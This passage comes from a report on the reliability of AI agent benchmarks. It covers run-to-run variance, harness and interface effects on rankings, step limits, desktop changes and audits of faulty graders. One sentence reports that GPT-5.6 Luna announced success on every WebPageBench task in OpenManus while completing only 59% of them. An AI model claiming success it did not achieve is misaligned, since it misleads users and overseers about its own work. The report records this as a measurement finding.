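Total scores look much more stable in another set of repeats, from *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tests short interactions with parts of a web page such as date pickers, sliders and menus. *ComponentBench* ran four models in two modes each and repeated every combination once on 278 tasks. In Pixel mode, the model sees only a screenshot and acts by giving screen coordinates. In Browser-Use mode, it also receives the page's structure. No combination's total score changed by more than 1.4 points between the two runs.

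Individual tasks were less steady. GPT-5 mini in Pixel mode passed 52.5% of the tasks both times, yet 17.3% of its results changed. That is 48 tasks. Since the total stayed the same, 24 must have gone from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass. The published percentages translate into these counts for all eight systems:

| Model and mode | Average success rate | Tasks that flipped | Change in the total, in tasks |
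|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Browser-Use | 95.1% | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Pixel | 87.4% | 26 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Browser-Use | 87.1% | 16 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pixel | 77.0% | 38 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, Browser-Use | 86.7% | 22 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, Pixel | 52.5% | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Browser-Use | 85.4% | 25 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Pixel | 80.6% | 34 | 4 |

Flips tend to cancel because nothing distinguishes one run from the other. A task that flips is as likely to have passed in the first run as in the second, so each flip is equally likely to raise or lower the difference between the totals by one. With *D* independent flips, the difference has a standard deviation of √*D* tasks. For 48 flips, this is 6.9 tasks, or 2.5 points.

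The results from Browser Use and *ComponentBench* are therefore compatible. If the 40 mixed tasks in Zunic's set all had the same chance of success, about 19 of the 106 tasks (18%) would flip between any two runs, nearly the same proportion as for GPT-5 mini in Pixel mode. But the typical difference between two totals is 4.1 points instead of 2.5, because there are only 106 tasks.

The totals of the eight *ComponentBench* systems also changed somewhat less than chance would usually produce. One system had 38 flips, which by the coin-toss rule should usually move its total by several tasks, but its total did not change. Differences as small as those across all eight systems would occur only about one time in twelve. The maximum difference of 1.4 points is therefore weak evidence that other totals will be as stable, particularly since each system ran only twice.

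Guan and colleagues note that their main rankings did not change between runs. For example, Gemini 3 Flash was always the strongest model, and every model did better with Browser-Use than with Pixel. Those gaps are large, and the small ones were less stable. In Browser-Use mode, the published averages imply that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite passed 241 tasks in one run and 243 in the other, while GPT-5 mini passed 239 and 243. Depending on which runs are compared, GPT-5 mini finished anywhere from two tasks ahead to four behind.

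### How two runs come apart

Researchers have rerun coding agents far more often than browser agents. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses, running each combination ten times at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at zero. With 500 software problems per run, this produced 60,000 trajectories. The standard deviation of a system's total score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. The gap between a system's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, which is consistent with those standard deviations because the range of ten normally distributed results averages about three standard deviations.

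Setting the temperature to zero did not make the totals steadier. Standard deviations were 1.0 to 1.8 points, no lower than at the recommended temperature for any of the six pairings of model and harness. At temperature zero, a model always chooses the word fragment, or token, that it calculates to be most likely. But rounding in that calculation can depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model chooses.

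The temperature setting also affected some agents' average scores. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, averaged 31.4% in one harness at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% and 63.8% in the same harness. An evaluator who chooses temperature zero to make results repeatable may therefore lower one system's score by 11 points and barely change another's, without getting repeatable results from either.

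Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trajectories token by token to see where the runs separated. For DeepSWE-preview at its recommended temperature, the median pair first differed at the fifth token. At temperature zero, the split came at token 56, still very early in a long trajectory. Everything the model writes becomes part of the context for its next step, so an early difference can change all that follows.

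In one case, a model was asked to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two runs at temperature zero produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens. In one run, the model then wrote that it would search for a particular class, so it searched a single file. In the other, it wrote that it would check the source code, so it searched a whole directory. After the narrow search, the model put new code in the wrong place and failed the task. The wider search led it to the right place, and it passed.

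The same mechanism should operate in browser agents, which also act on a growing record of their own steps. Browsers add other sources of variation: pages load at different speeds, live sites change their contents, and a site may block an agent in one run and admit it in the next. Coding agents mostly work on files that stay the same until the agents edit them. Both coding harnesses kept the whole conversation in context, while some browser harnesses discard old page views. Discarding them could reduce the variation between runs, but nobody in this study tested that.

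These figures need adjusting for the number of tasks in a browser benchmark. If individual tasks were equally unstable, a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points on 500 tasks would become 0.9 to 2.3 points on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web, and 1.5 to 3.9 points on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0. Recent systems may be steadier, since only 2 of 50 OSWorld tasks had mixed results in the five runs of GPT-6 Astra described earlier.

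### The few repeated entries on OSWorld-Verified

By the same adjustment, the coding figures would correspond to 0.8 to 2.1 points on the 361 tasks of OSWorld-Verified. This is close to what the leaderboard contains. In Yutori's copy, 16 entries have more than one run, and their standard deviations range from 0.2 to 2.2 points. A selection shows how unevenly evaluators have measured them:

| Entry | Average success rate | Runs | Standard deviation, in points |
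|---|---|---|---|
| Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | 2 | 2.2 |
| Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.0% | 5 | 1.1 |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 62.6% | 10 | 1.5 |
| Agentic-Lybic-Maestro, 50 steps | 56.9% | 2 | 0.2 |
| OpenCUA-72B, 100 steps | 45.0% | 3 | 0.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, 100 steps | 27.4% | 2 | 2.2 |

Seven of the 16 entries have two runs and another seven have three. A standard deviation from two runs only restates the difference between them. Agentic-Lybic-Maestro's standard deviation of 0.2 points may mean that it is very consistent, or that its flips happened to cancel, as they did for GPT-5 mini. The most informative figure is the 1.5 points for Agent S3 with GPT-5, which comes from ten runs, but even there a 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 1.0 to 2.7 points.

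That figure agrees with the study of the same system's tasks. If 42% of 361 tasks are mixed and the system averages 62.6%, the calculation used for Browser Use gives a limit of about 1.6 points. So a system can have mixed results on about 150 tasks while its overall score usually stays within 2 points of its average.

All the other entries have only one run. Their "0.0" means that variation between runs was not measured, since a single result always equals its own average. A reader who took the column literally would conclude that Holo3 is the least reliable system in the top ten.

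The entries in third, fourth and fifth place scored 83.6%, 83.4% and 82.8%. If their scores varied between runs as much as those of Agent S3 with GPT-5, that variation alone would give the difference between any two of them a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Systems that pass more than 80% of tasks probably vary less. But even if each had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the lowest in the coding experiment, the standard deviation of the difference would be 1.0 points, which is more than the 0.8 points between third place and fifth.

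Averaging a few runs reduces the noise, but not always enough to rank two systems. *PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 120 tasks in the web version of PowerPoint. Averaged over three runs per model, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%. If about 17% of tasks flip between runs, as for GPT-5 mini in Pixel mode, the standard error of that gap on these tasks alone is about 2.2 points, so the 3-point lead is less than 1.5 standard errors.

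### One number for consistency

The intraclass correlation condenses repeated runs into a single number. The shares of variance given earlier for GPT-4o and GPT-5 on GAIA were intraclass correlations:

intraclass correlation = task variance / (task variance + attempt variance).

A value of 1 means the system gets the same result on a task every time, and a value of 0 means the tasks do not differ in difficulty for that system, so all the variation is luck. Mustahsan and colleagues follow a guideline that calls values of at least 0.75 good and values below 0.5 poor.

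They also argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the intraclass correlation improves as well. That rule seems too strict. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining several documents, GPT-5 with search scored 77.3% and GPT-4o with search scored 63.5%, but the intraclass correlation was 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.74 for GPT-4o. GPT-5's attempts were somewhat less consistent, with an attempt variance of 0.09 against 0.06, but the task variance changed more, falling by about half from 0.17 to 0.09. When a system passes most questions, the questions can differ less in difficulty for it, so the correlation falls even if the system is no less reliable.

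The web results have the same problem. About 17% or 18% of tasks flip between runs for both GPT-5 mini in Pixel mode and GPT-5.5 in Browser Use's test, if the mixed tasks in the latter are equally uncertain. Their intraclass correlations would still differ, at about 0.65 and 0.34, because GPT-5 mini passes half its tasks and GPT-5.5 passes 84%. Intraclass correlation is useful for comparing two systems with similar scores on the same tasks, or for deciding whether to add runs or tasks, but it is a poor way to compare consistency across benchmarks.

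### Errors that every run repeats

A task that fails in every run adds nothing to run-to-run variance, even if it fails because the harness always leaves a button out of the page description. Such errors can raise the intraclass correlation, since they look like real differences in task difficulty. More runs would make the accuracy estimate more precise but would not remove the bias these errors cause.

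Repeated runs on one occasion also don't show how much results vary between occasions. Agent S3 with GPT-5 averages 62.6% over ten runs on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard. In the study by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, GPT-5 with Agent S3's settings averaged 57.6% over three. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, the two averages should differ by about 1 point, but they differ by 5. Nobody has explained the gap, though the setups may have differed, or the model or the live websites may have changed in between.

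Faulty grading can be just as consistent. One OSWorld task asks the agent to write the addresses of five self-service visa machines in a district of Shenzhen into an open document. The grading script splits the document at every space and line break and fails it unless there are exactly three pieces. An agent that listed five addresses, as asked, failed in all three runs. When the researchers changed the instruction to ask for three addresses on separate lines with no other text, the agent passed in all three runs.

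## Experiments that change the harness or the website

Changing the harness can expose errors that every repeated run shares. Researchers have also kept the harness the same and altered the website or desktop. Such a change leaves the ranking intact if it moves every system's score by about the same amount, but if it helps some models and hurts others, a small lead may exist only under the original conditions.

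### The same models in two harnesses

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested ten model settings on the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks in both SeeAct and Browser-Use. SeeAct works from screenshots, while Browser-Use also gives the model a list of the page's elements. The leaderboard's pages for *SeeAct* and *Browser-Use* give these scores, each from a single run ("high" and "low" refer to reasoning effort):

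| Model setting | SeeAct | Browser-Use | Change from SeeAct to Browser-Use, in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 32.0% | −31 |
| o3 | 39.0% | 29.0% | −30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 40.0% | +10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high | 36.7% | 39.3% | +8 |
| o4-mini, high | 32.0% | 20.0% | −36 |
| o4-mini, low | 31.7% | 18.3% | −40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% | 36.3% | +18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 30.3% | 39.3% | +27 |
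| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 38.3% | +30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | 29.0% | +7 |

The two harnesses have nearly equal average accuracy, 33.4% for SeeAct and 32.2% for Browser-Use. But switching from SeeAct to Browser-Use lowered the accuracy of GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini by 10 to 13 points and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 9 or 10. All six changes exceed the 8-point threshold for single runs on 300 tasks, so they are probably real. The gains for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash are too small to be sure of.

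The order changes a great deal. GPT-5 is first in SeeAct and sixth in Browser-Use, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rises from ninth to fourth. The ten settings form 45 pairs, of which 19 swap order, 22 keep it, and four are tied in one of the harnesses.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that Claude models do better in Browser-Use and OpenAI models in SeeAct. GPT-4.1 doesn't fit this pattern, and it is the only OpenAI model in the set that does not reason at length before answering, so Browser-Use may have worked poorly with OpenAI's reasoning models in particular.

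Browser-Use does not favour Claude models on every benchmark. On the 33 AssistantBench questions, o3 scored 38.8% in Browser-Use, GPT-5 scored 35.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 16.7%. Conflicting instructions may partly explain this. AssistantBench's instructions tell agents not to guess, and Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even after finding the right information. They also tell agents to leave the reply blank if they find nothing, while the harness's instructions require a reply and a flag marking failure. Some models therefore explained why they had no answer, and the grader marked the explanation wrong. With so few questions, the 22-point gap between o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is only about two standard errors.

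All the models in the table date from February to August 2025, and according to a notice on *Online Mind2Web*, the team has paused adding models while it works on measuring reliability. Steel.dev, a company that collects agent scores from many evaluators, lists 97.0% for the commercial agent Browser Use Cloud as the best result on the benchmark. The table is therefore weak evidence of which models lead now, but it is still the clearest web example of a harness changing how models rank.

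Changing the harness can also leave a model's total score almost unchanged. In Steel.dev's *Online Mind2Web* table, GPT-4o scored 30.7% in SeeAct and 30.0% in Browser Use. SeeAct scored higher on easy tasks (60.2% against 55.4%), Browser Use scored slightly higher on medium ones, and they tied on hard ones.

### What the model sees

SeeAct and Browser-Use differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into six parts: what the model observes, how the harness assembles its context, the loop that controls each step, the available actions, the storage of state and files, and the checks on the agent's work. A cleaner experiment changes one or two of these parts and keeps the rest the same.

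Guan and colleagues ran four modes on all 2,910 tasks of *ComponentBench*. Three use the same harness and differ only in what the model receives as input and how it refers to a target. Pixel mode, described earlier, uses a plain screenshot and coordinates. AX-tree mode provides a screenshot and the accessibility tree. Set-of-Marks mode labels the elements with their numbers on the screenshot. The fourth mode runs the tasks in a different harness, Browser-Use.

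| Model | AX-tree | Set-of-Marks | Pixel | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 73.5% | 63.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 54.4% | 50.5% | 78.8% |

GPT-5 mini leads GPT-5.4 by 1.6 points with the accessibility tree but trails it by 34.9 points with only a screenshot. The 95% intervals extend at most 1.9 points on either side of each score, so this change in the gap is far too large to be chance. Gemini 3 Flash leads the second-placed model in all four modes, by between 1.6 points (Pixel) and 8.6 points (Set-of-Marks).

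The likely explanation is that the accessibility tree spares models from working out visually where a button is, which some do badly. Labels on the screenshot help models that are weak at this, but they also cover parts of the page. GPT-5.4 did 6.8 points better with a plain screenshot than with a labelled one, and GPT-5.4 mini did 2.4 points better.

The best mode also depends on the task. On text editors and similar components, the six models averaged 83.6% in Browser-Use and 46.4% in Pixel mode. On dragging and dropping, they averaged 29.7% in Browser-Use, 57.4% in Pixel mode and 72.1% in AX-tree mode. Browser-Use operates on the page's code, and Guan and colleagues found that this cannot reproduce a real drag across a project board. Browser-Use would therefore score much higher on a benchmark with many text editors than on one with many such boards.

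### Actions, steps and retries

Harnesses differ in what counts as a step. *ComponentBench* limits every mode to 20 steps, but a Browser-Use step can contain four actions, so Browser-Use can take up to 80 actions while the other modes can take only 20. This probably explains part of its advantage. A step can also do more when a harness allows code as well as clicks, since a short script can replace many clicks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 9.4-point gain inside Pointer Agent, described earlier, may come partly from code, but Pointer's software could have helped in other ways.

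How a harness handles a badly formatted action can matter as much as which actions it allows. One harness supplied with τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, ends the attempt if the model makes a formatting mistake in a tool call. Another, ReAct, lets the model continue. A model that often makes this mistake would fail many tasks in the first harness, even if it were no worse at customer service.

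A larger step budget usually raises scores, with diminishing returns. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's OSWorld-Verified results, given earlier, raising the budget from 15 to 50 steps added 0.43 points per extra step, and raising it from 50 to 100 added 0.10 per extra step. The second increase still added 4.8 points in total, six times the gap between third and fifth place on that leaderboard.

Step budgets can also change the ranking, because some models solve tasks in fewer steps than others. *ComponentBench* records how many steps a person needed for each task. In AX-tree mode with the full 20 steps, GPT-5.4 leads GPT-5.4 mini by 81.5% to 79.1%. If only tasks solved within the person's number of steps count, GPT-5.4 mini leads by 69.0% to 56.5%. Within twice that number, it still leads by 73.8% to 72.4%. These figures only approximate the effect of a tighter budget, since a model told about the limit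 might work differently. A larger budget might have raised the score of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which used all 20 steps on 87% of tasks and passed 12.6%.

A limit on the length of a model's output can have a similar effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) describe a task that no model could have completed because of such a limit. In their benchmark, ComtradeBench, agents have to download trade records page by page from a mock data service, clean them and submit them. The agents don't use a browser, but they have to handle multi-page results and failed requests, as they would on a website.

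The task in question has 750 records, and each takes about 54 tokens to submit. A complete answer needs about 40,500 tokens, but the harness allowed 6,000, or 12,000 for reasoning models. At most 111 or 222 records could fit, which is 15% or 30% of the total. The score, F₁, combines precision (the share of submitted records that are correct) with recall (the share of correct records that were submitted):

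F₁ = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

The output limit capped F₁ at 0.26 even with perfect precision, or at 0.46 with the larger allowance. The best of the six models tested scored 0.127. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues left the task out of their main results because it measured the output limit rather than the models.

Some harnesses let the agent try again after a failure. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues allowed up to five retries on OSWorld, first telling the agent only that it had failed. In a separate test, they gave it an explanation of what was wrong, written by a language model playing the user.

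| Model | No retries | Told only that it failed | Told what was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

Retries helped the weakest model most. GPT-5's lead over Kimi shrank from 6.8 points to 2.2, and then to 0.3. The retries relied on the benchmark's grader to detect failures, which would be unfair on a leaderboard. A harness that had to detect the agent's mistakes by itself would probably gain less from retries.

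### When the harness does the model's work

A harness can also make very different models look equal. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran seven models on one ComtradeBench task in two harnesses, five times each. The original harness fetched every page, retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records itself. The stripped-down version left all of this to the model.

In the original harness, all seven models submitted the same data and scored a perfect 1.0. In the stripped-down harness, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still scored 1.0, but GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero. The original harness had produced the seven-way tie, which suggests that systems may also score close together on a leaderboard because they share software that handles most of the difficult parts of the task.

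The stripped-down harness also biases the results. Llama scored zero mainly because it did not submit the records in the required way. In an intermediate harness that handled the submission, it retrieved about 83% of the records. Giving the model more of the work therefore reveals some differences in ability, but it can also cause a model to score zero because of one clerical weakness.

Browser harnesses also do many small jobs, such as waiting for a page to load or removing old page views from the context. Nobody has run an equivalent experiment that moves these jobs to the model one at a time, so their contribution to web scores is unknown.

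### Twenty-four pairings on one set of websites

The most extensive recent comparison of web harnesses comes from Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026), in *WebPageBench*. It has 152 tasks on six mock Russian-language sites, including a marketplace, a rail-ticket service and a hotel search. The sites record each meaningful action, such as adding an item to the basket, and a script checks that log for the required actions. The leaderboard has 24 pairings of model and harness, each run once. Four models appear in more than one harness:

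| Model | Browser-Use | OpenManus | OpenHands | Best other harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.1% | 82.2% | 57.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | 59.2% | 62.5% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.9% | 71.1% | 45.4% | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.7% | 76.3% | – | 75.0% |

Among the three named harnesses, DeepSeek leads in Browser-Use, Gemini in OpenManus and GPT-5.6 Luna in OpenHands. The OpenManus version carries out its actions through Browser-Use and shows every model here except DeepSeek the same elements and screenshots as the Browser-Use harness does. It differs mainly in its prompts. Gemini completed 17 more tasks in OpenManus than in Browser-Use, and GPT-5.6 Luna completed 17 fewer.

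That is a relative change of 34 tasks, or 22.4 points. If the four scores are treated as independent, the standard error is 7.3 points, so a change this large would rarely arise by chance. However, 87 of the 152 tasks are variants of others with a different calendar, menu or colour theme. If the benchmark gave only as much information as its 65 original tasks, the standard error would be 11.1 points and the change would still be about two standard errors. Emelyanov and colleagues also developed Ouroboros, the harness in which GPT-5.6 Luna scored 79.6%, so they may have put more work into it than into the others.

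Page structure again made a large difference. Qwen3.8-27B scored 73.7% to 76.3% in the three harnesses that supplied it and 48.0% in one that supplied only screenshots. The screenshot-only harness also has its own prompts and actions, so this comparison is less controlled than the one in *ComponentBench*.

*WebPageBench* also records whether the agent announced that it had finished. In OpenManus, GPT-5.6 Luna announced success on every task but completed only 59% of them. In OpenHands, 18 of Gemini's 87 successful attempts ended without an announcement. This leaderboard counts those attempts as passes, but a benchmark that required an announcement would count them as failures.

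Counting a task as a success only if the model also reports completing it can be enough to reverse a small lead. The smaller of Microsoft's two Fara-1.5 models completed 97 tasks and the larger completed 95, but the larger leads by 84 to 75 when only reported successes count. The ranking therefore depends on whether the user needs to be told that the task is done.

### How little 15 tasks can show

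Small harness studies have the same problem as small leaderboards. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested three models on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench in each of four harnesses, with one attempt per task.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 73.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Few-shot | 73.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Act | 66.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| ReAct | 53.3% | 46.7% | 40.0% |

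GPT-4o ties with Sonnet in one harness and comes last in another, which looks like the reversals on the web benchmarks. Its largest change, 26.7 points, is a net difference of four tasks. It passed six tasks with tool-calling that it failed with ReAct, and failed two that it passed with ReAct. If each of these eight differences had been equally likely to favor tool-calling or ReAct, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time.

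When the team reran Sonnet with tool-calling and the same setup, two tasks changed from fail to pass, which raised its score from 73.3% to 86.7%. That increase is half the size of the largest harness effect in the table.

The most consistent result is that ReAct came last for all three models. If the harnesses were equally good, the same one would finish last all three times by luck in about one in 16 experiments, ignoring ties. This is suggestive evidence about the average effect of a harness, not about which model is better. Kapoor and colleagues discarded the few-shot harness's results on τ-bench's airline tasks after finding that its prompt included examples from the test itself. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues used the retail tasks, where nobody has reported the same fault.

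### Changes to the website or desktop

Real websites change their layouts, run experiments on visitors and sometimes fail to load. Testers can introduce such changes deliberately while keeping the model, harness and instruction the same.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed only the appearance and time zone of the OSWorld desktop. One version had a larger cursor, different icons, the dock at the bottom of the screen and a clock on Tokyo time. Another had new wallpaper, a smaller cursor, the dock on the right and London time. These changes did not affect how the applications worked or whether an answer was correct. The team compared three runs on the normal desktop with a set of one normal run and one run on each altered version.

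| Model | Average success rate, normal → mixed set | Passed in all three runs, normal → mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 67.5% | 61.2% → 55.7% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% → 56.1% | 45.4% → 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% → 51.6% | 35.7% → 35.5% |

Only Claude's declines were statistically significant. One run in each mixed set used the normal desktop, so the averages understate the effect. If Claude's normal run was typical, its two altered runs averaged about 66.2%, a drop of 4 points. By the same calculation, GPT-5 lost about 2 points and Kimi gained about 1.

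The three models kept their order because they started far apart. Even so, GPT-5's lead over Kimi would have halved, from 6.8 points to about 3.4. A different dock and cursor could easily have reversed the order of systems separated by 2 points.

Crowded pages have a larger effect, at least on agents that rely on screenshots. On *ComponentBench*, models in Pixel mode averaged 14.3 points lower on tasks with moderate visual clutter than on uncluttered tasks. The drop was only 0.2 points in AX-tree mode and 0.8 in Browser-Use. Tight spacing lowered scores by 13.6 points in Pixel mode and 4.5 in AX-tree mode. A model that uses coordinates has to distinguish a button from its neighbours, while the accessibility tree lists the button the same way however many elements surround it.

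Clutter even changed the best mode for one model, GPT-5.4. On uncluttered pages, it scored 86.1% in Pixel mode and 81.6% in AX-tree mode. On moderately cluttered pages, it scored 72.6% in Pixel mode and 82.3% in AX-tree mode. The two groups of pages had different tasks, so the decline in Pixel mode may partly reflect harder tasks. But both modes faced the same tasks within each group, so the reversal between modes doesn't have this problem.

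*WebPageBench* can show the same task with, for example, a pop-up calendar or a plain date field, while keeping the instruction and the grading rule the same. In 82 of its 87 variants, only one control or the colour theme changes. The difference in an agent's success rate between the original tasks and their variants would measure its sensitivity to these changes. The published scores combine originals and variants, so they do not yet show this difference.

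Adding faults tests whether an agent can recover from them. ComtradeBench does this with a data service that sometimes rejects requests, repeats records or changes the contents of a page between visits. Faults also occur without anyone adding them. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in about 40% of failed attempts on AssistantBench and two other benchmarks.

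One design choice in a service can decide whether an agent succeeds. GPT-4o began every attempt at the duplicates task by asking for page 0, but the service numbers its pages from 1 and returned an error with a flag suggesting a retry. In 14 of 30 attempts, GPT-4o eventually asked for page 1 and completed the task perfectly. In the other 16, it repeated the same request until it gave up, and submitted nothing useful. Numbering the pages from 0, or sending a clearer error message, might have raised the success rate from 47% to nearly 100%.

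When faults are introduced, models with similar average scores can also rank differently on their worst runs. Over 50 runs each with various faults, GPT-5 had a mean F₁ of 0.930 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.924. In the worst fifth of their runs, Haiku averaged 0.799 and GPT-5 averaged 0.720. GPT-5 had more perfect runs but failed completely at least once, while Haiku never scored below 0.787. A buyer who can't check the output might reasonably prefer Haiku despite its slightly lower average.

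### One common harness or each developer's best

When the harness affects how models rank, some evaluators want every model to run in the same harness, while others want each developer to use whichever harness works best.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. Most of their evidence comes from coding. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's own harness, a difference of 9.5 points. That gain is large, but the comparison is selective because it sets the range across six models against one model's gain.

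They propose a more systematic test, which divides the variation in a grid of scores into three parts:

Var(score) = variance between models + variance between harnesses + variance from their interaction.

The variance between models is calculated from each model's average over all harnesses, and the variance between harnesses from each harness's average over all models. The interaction is the remaining variance, which is large when a harness helps some models and hurts others. For the ten model settings on Online-Mind2Web, models account for 53% of the variance, harnesses for 1% and the interaction for 46%. Chance in single runs probably accounts for less than a fifth of the interaction.

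These figures support only part of the argument. Neither SeeAct nor Browser-Use is much better overall, so the harness alone explains almost none of the variation in accuracy. But the fit between model and harness matters nearly as much as the model. The grid has only two harnesses and includes some weak models, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues limit their claim to leading models of similar ability. Accuracy would vary less between such models, so the fit would probably matter even more relative to the model.

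A common harness removes many differences that have nothing to do with the model, so developers cannot gain an advantage from extra retries, a larger budget or prompts written for the benchmark. It also saves work and makes mistakes easier to find. Kapoor and colleagues report that connecting a benchmark could take a person a week before they built shared infrastructure, and that harnesses sometimes failed silently and lowered a model's score.

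But no harness is neutral, and which of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 comes first depends on whether the harness is SeeAct or Browser-Use. A harness general enough for every benchmark may also lower every model's score. On two benchmarks of coding and research tasks, Kapoor and colleagues' general-purpose harness scored lower than a specialised one in 20 of 24 comparisons. Guan and colleagues say their results may underestimate GPT and Claude models because they did not use the interfaces that OpenAI and Anthropic built for computer use. This problem could grow, because Guo and colleagues report that developers increasingly train models and harnesses together.

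Letting developers choose the harness is better for buyers, who will use the model in a harness and want to know how well the two work together. A model that needs a special harness is no worse for a customer who receives both. But the score then also reflects how much effort went into the harness. An evaluator who tried GPT-5.6 Luna only in OpenManus would report 59.2% on *WebPageBench*, while one who tried all five available harnesses could report 79.6%.

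Trying several harnesses also inflates the best score by chance. Suppose five harnesses are equally good, and each run has a standard deviation of 2 points. If each harness is run once, the highest score will be 2.3 points above the true rate on average. A developer who reports that score could gain a typical leaderboard lead without improving anything. Rerunning the winning harness and reporting only the new result would remove this bias.

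Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept comparisons that run all models in one fully specified harness or run every model in several harnesses. In either case, evaluators would have to publish the harness along with the score. Using several harnesses gives better evidence about the models because it shows whether a lead survives a change of harness, but it costs far more. One pass through Online-Mind2Web cost Kapoor and colleagues over $450 on average, though according to a later warning on the leaderboard, some of its recorded costs are double the true amount. At that price, running ten models three times in each of five harnesses would cost about $68,000, or $34,000 if all the recorded costs were double the true amount. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the benchmark because they expected its runs to cost about $20,000.

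## Audits of the tasks and the graders

Testing models in several harnesses shows whether a lead holds when the software changes, but every score still depends on the tasks and the grader. Auditors look for faults in both by reviewing the tasks, the grading rules and the records of finished attempts.

### Wrong verdicts among recorded failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 audit of 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Fifty-seven came from published OSWorld-Verified runs and 93 from *AgentRewardBench*, a collection of web-agent attempts (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025).

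Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, read every trajectory with its screenshots and judged whether the agent had really failed. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the trajectories, including all those the models disagreed on. When the human reviewers agreed, their verdict was final, and a majority vote decided the rest.

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3%, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases, the agent had completed the task but the grader rejected the result. In the other seven, the task was broken, so the agent had no fair chance of passing.

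| Benchmark | Failures audited | Correct result rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (tasks that depend on images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (tasks in business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |

The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks by their rate of wrong verdicts. A Wilson interval for WebArena's rate runs from 10% to 42%, and WorkArena's rate could be as high as 14%, even though the audit found no wrong verdicts there.

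On a WebArena task about a books forum, an agent correctly listed the five posts among the top ten that recommended a single book, but the grader marked the answer wrong. One broken OSWorld task involved showing the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, from another.

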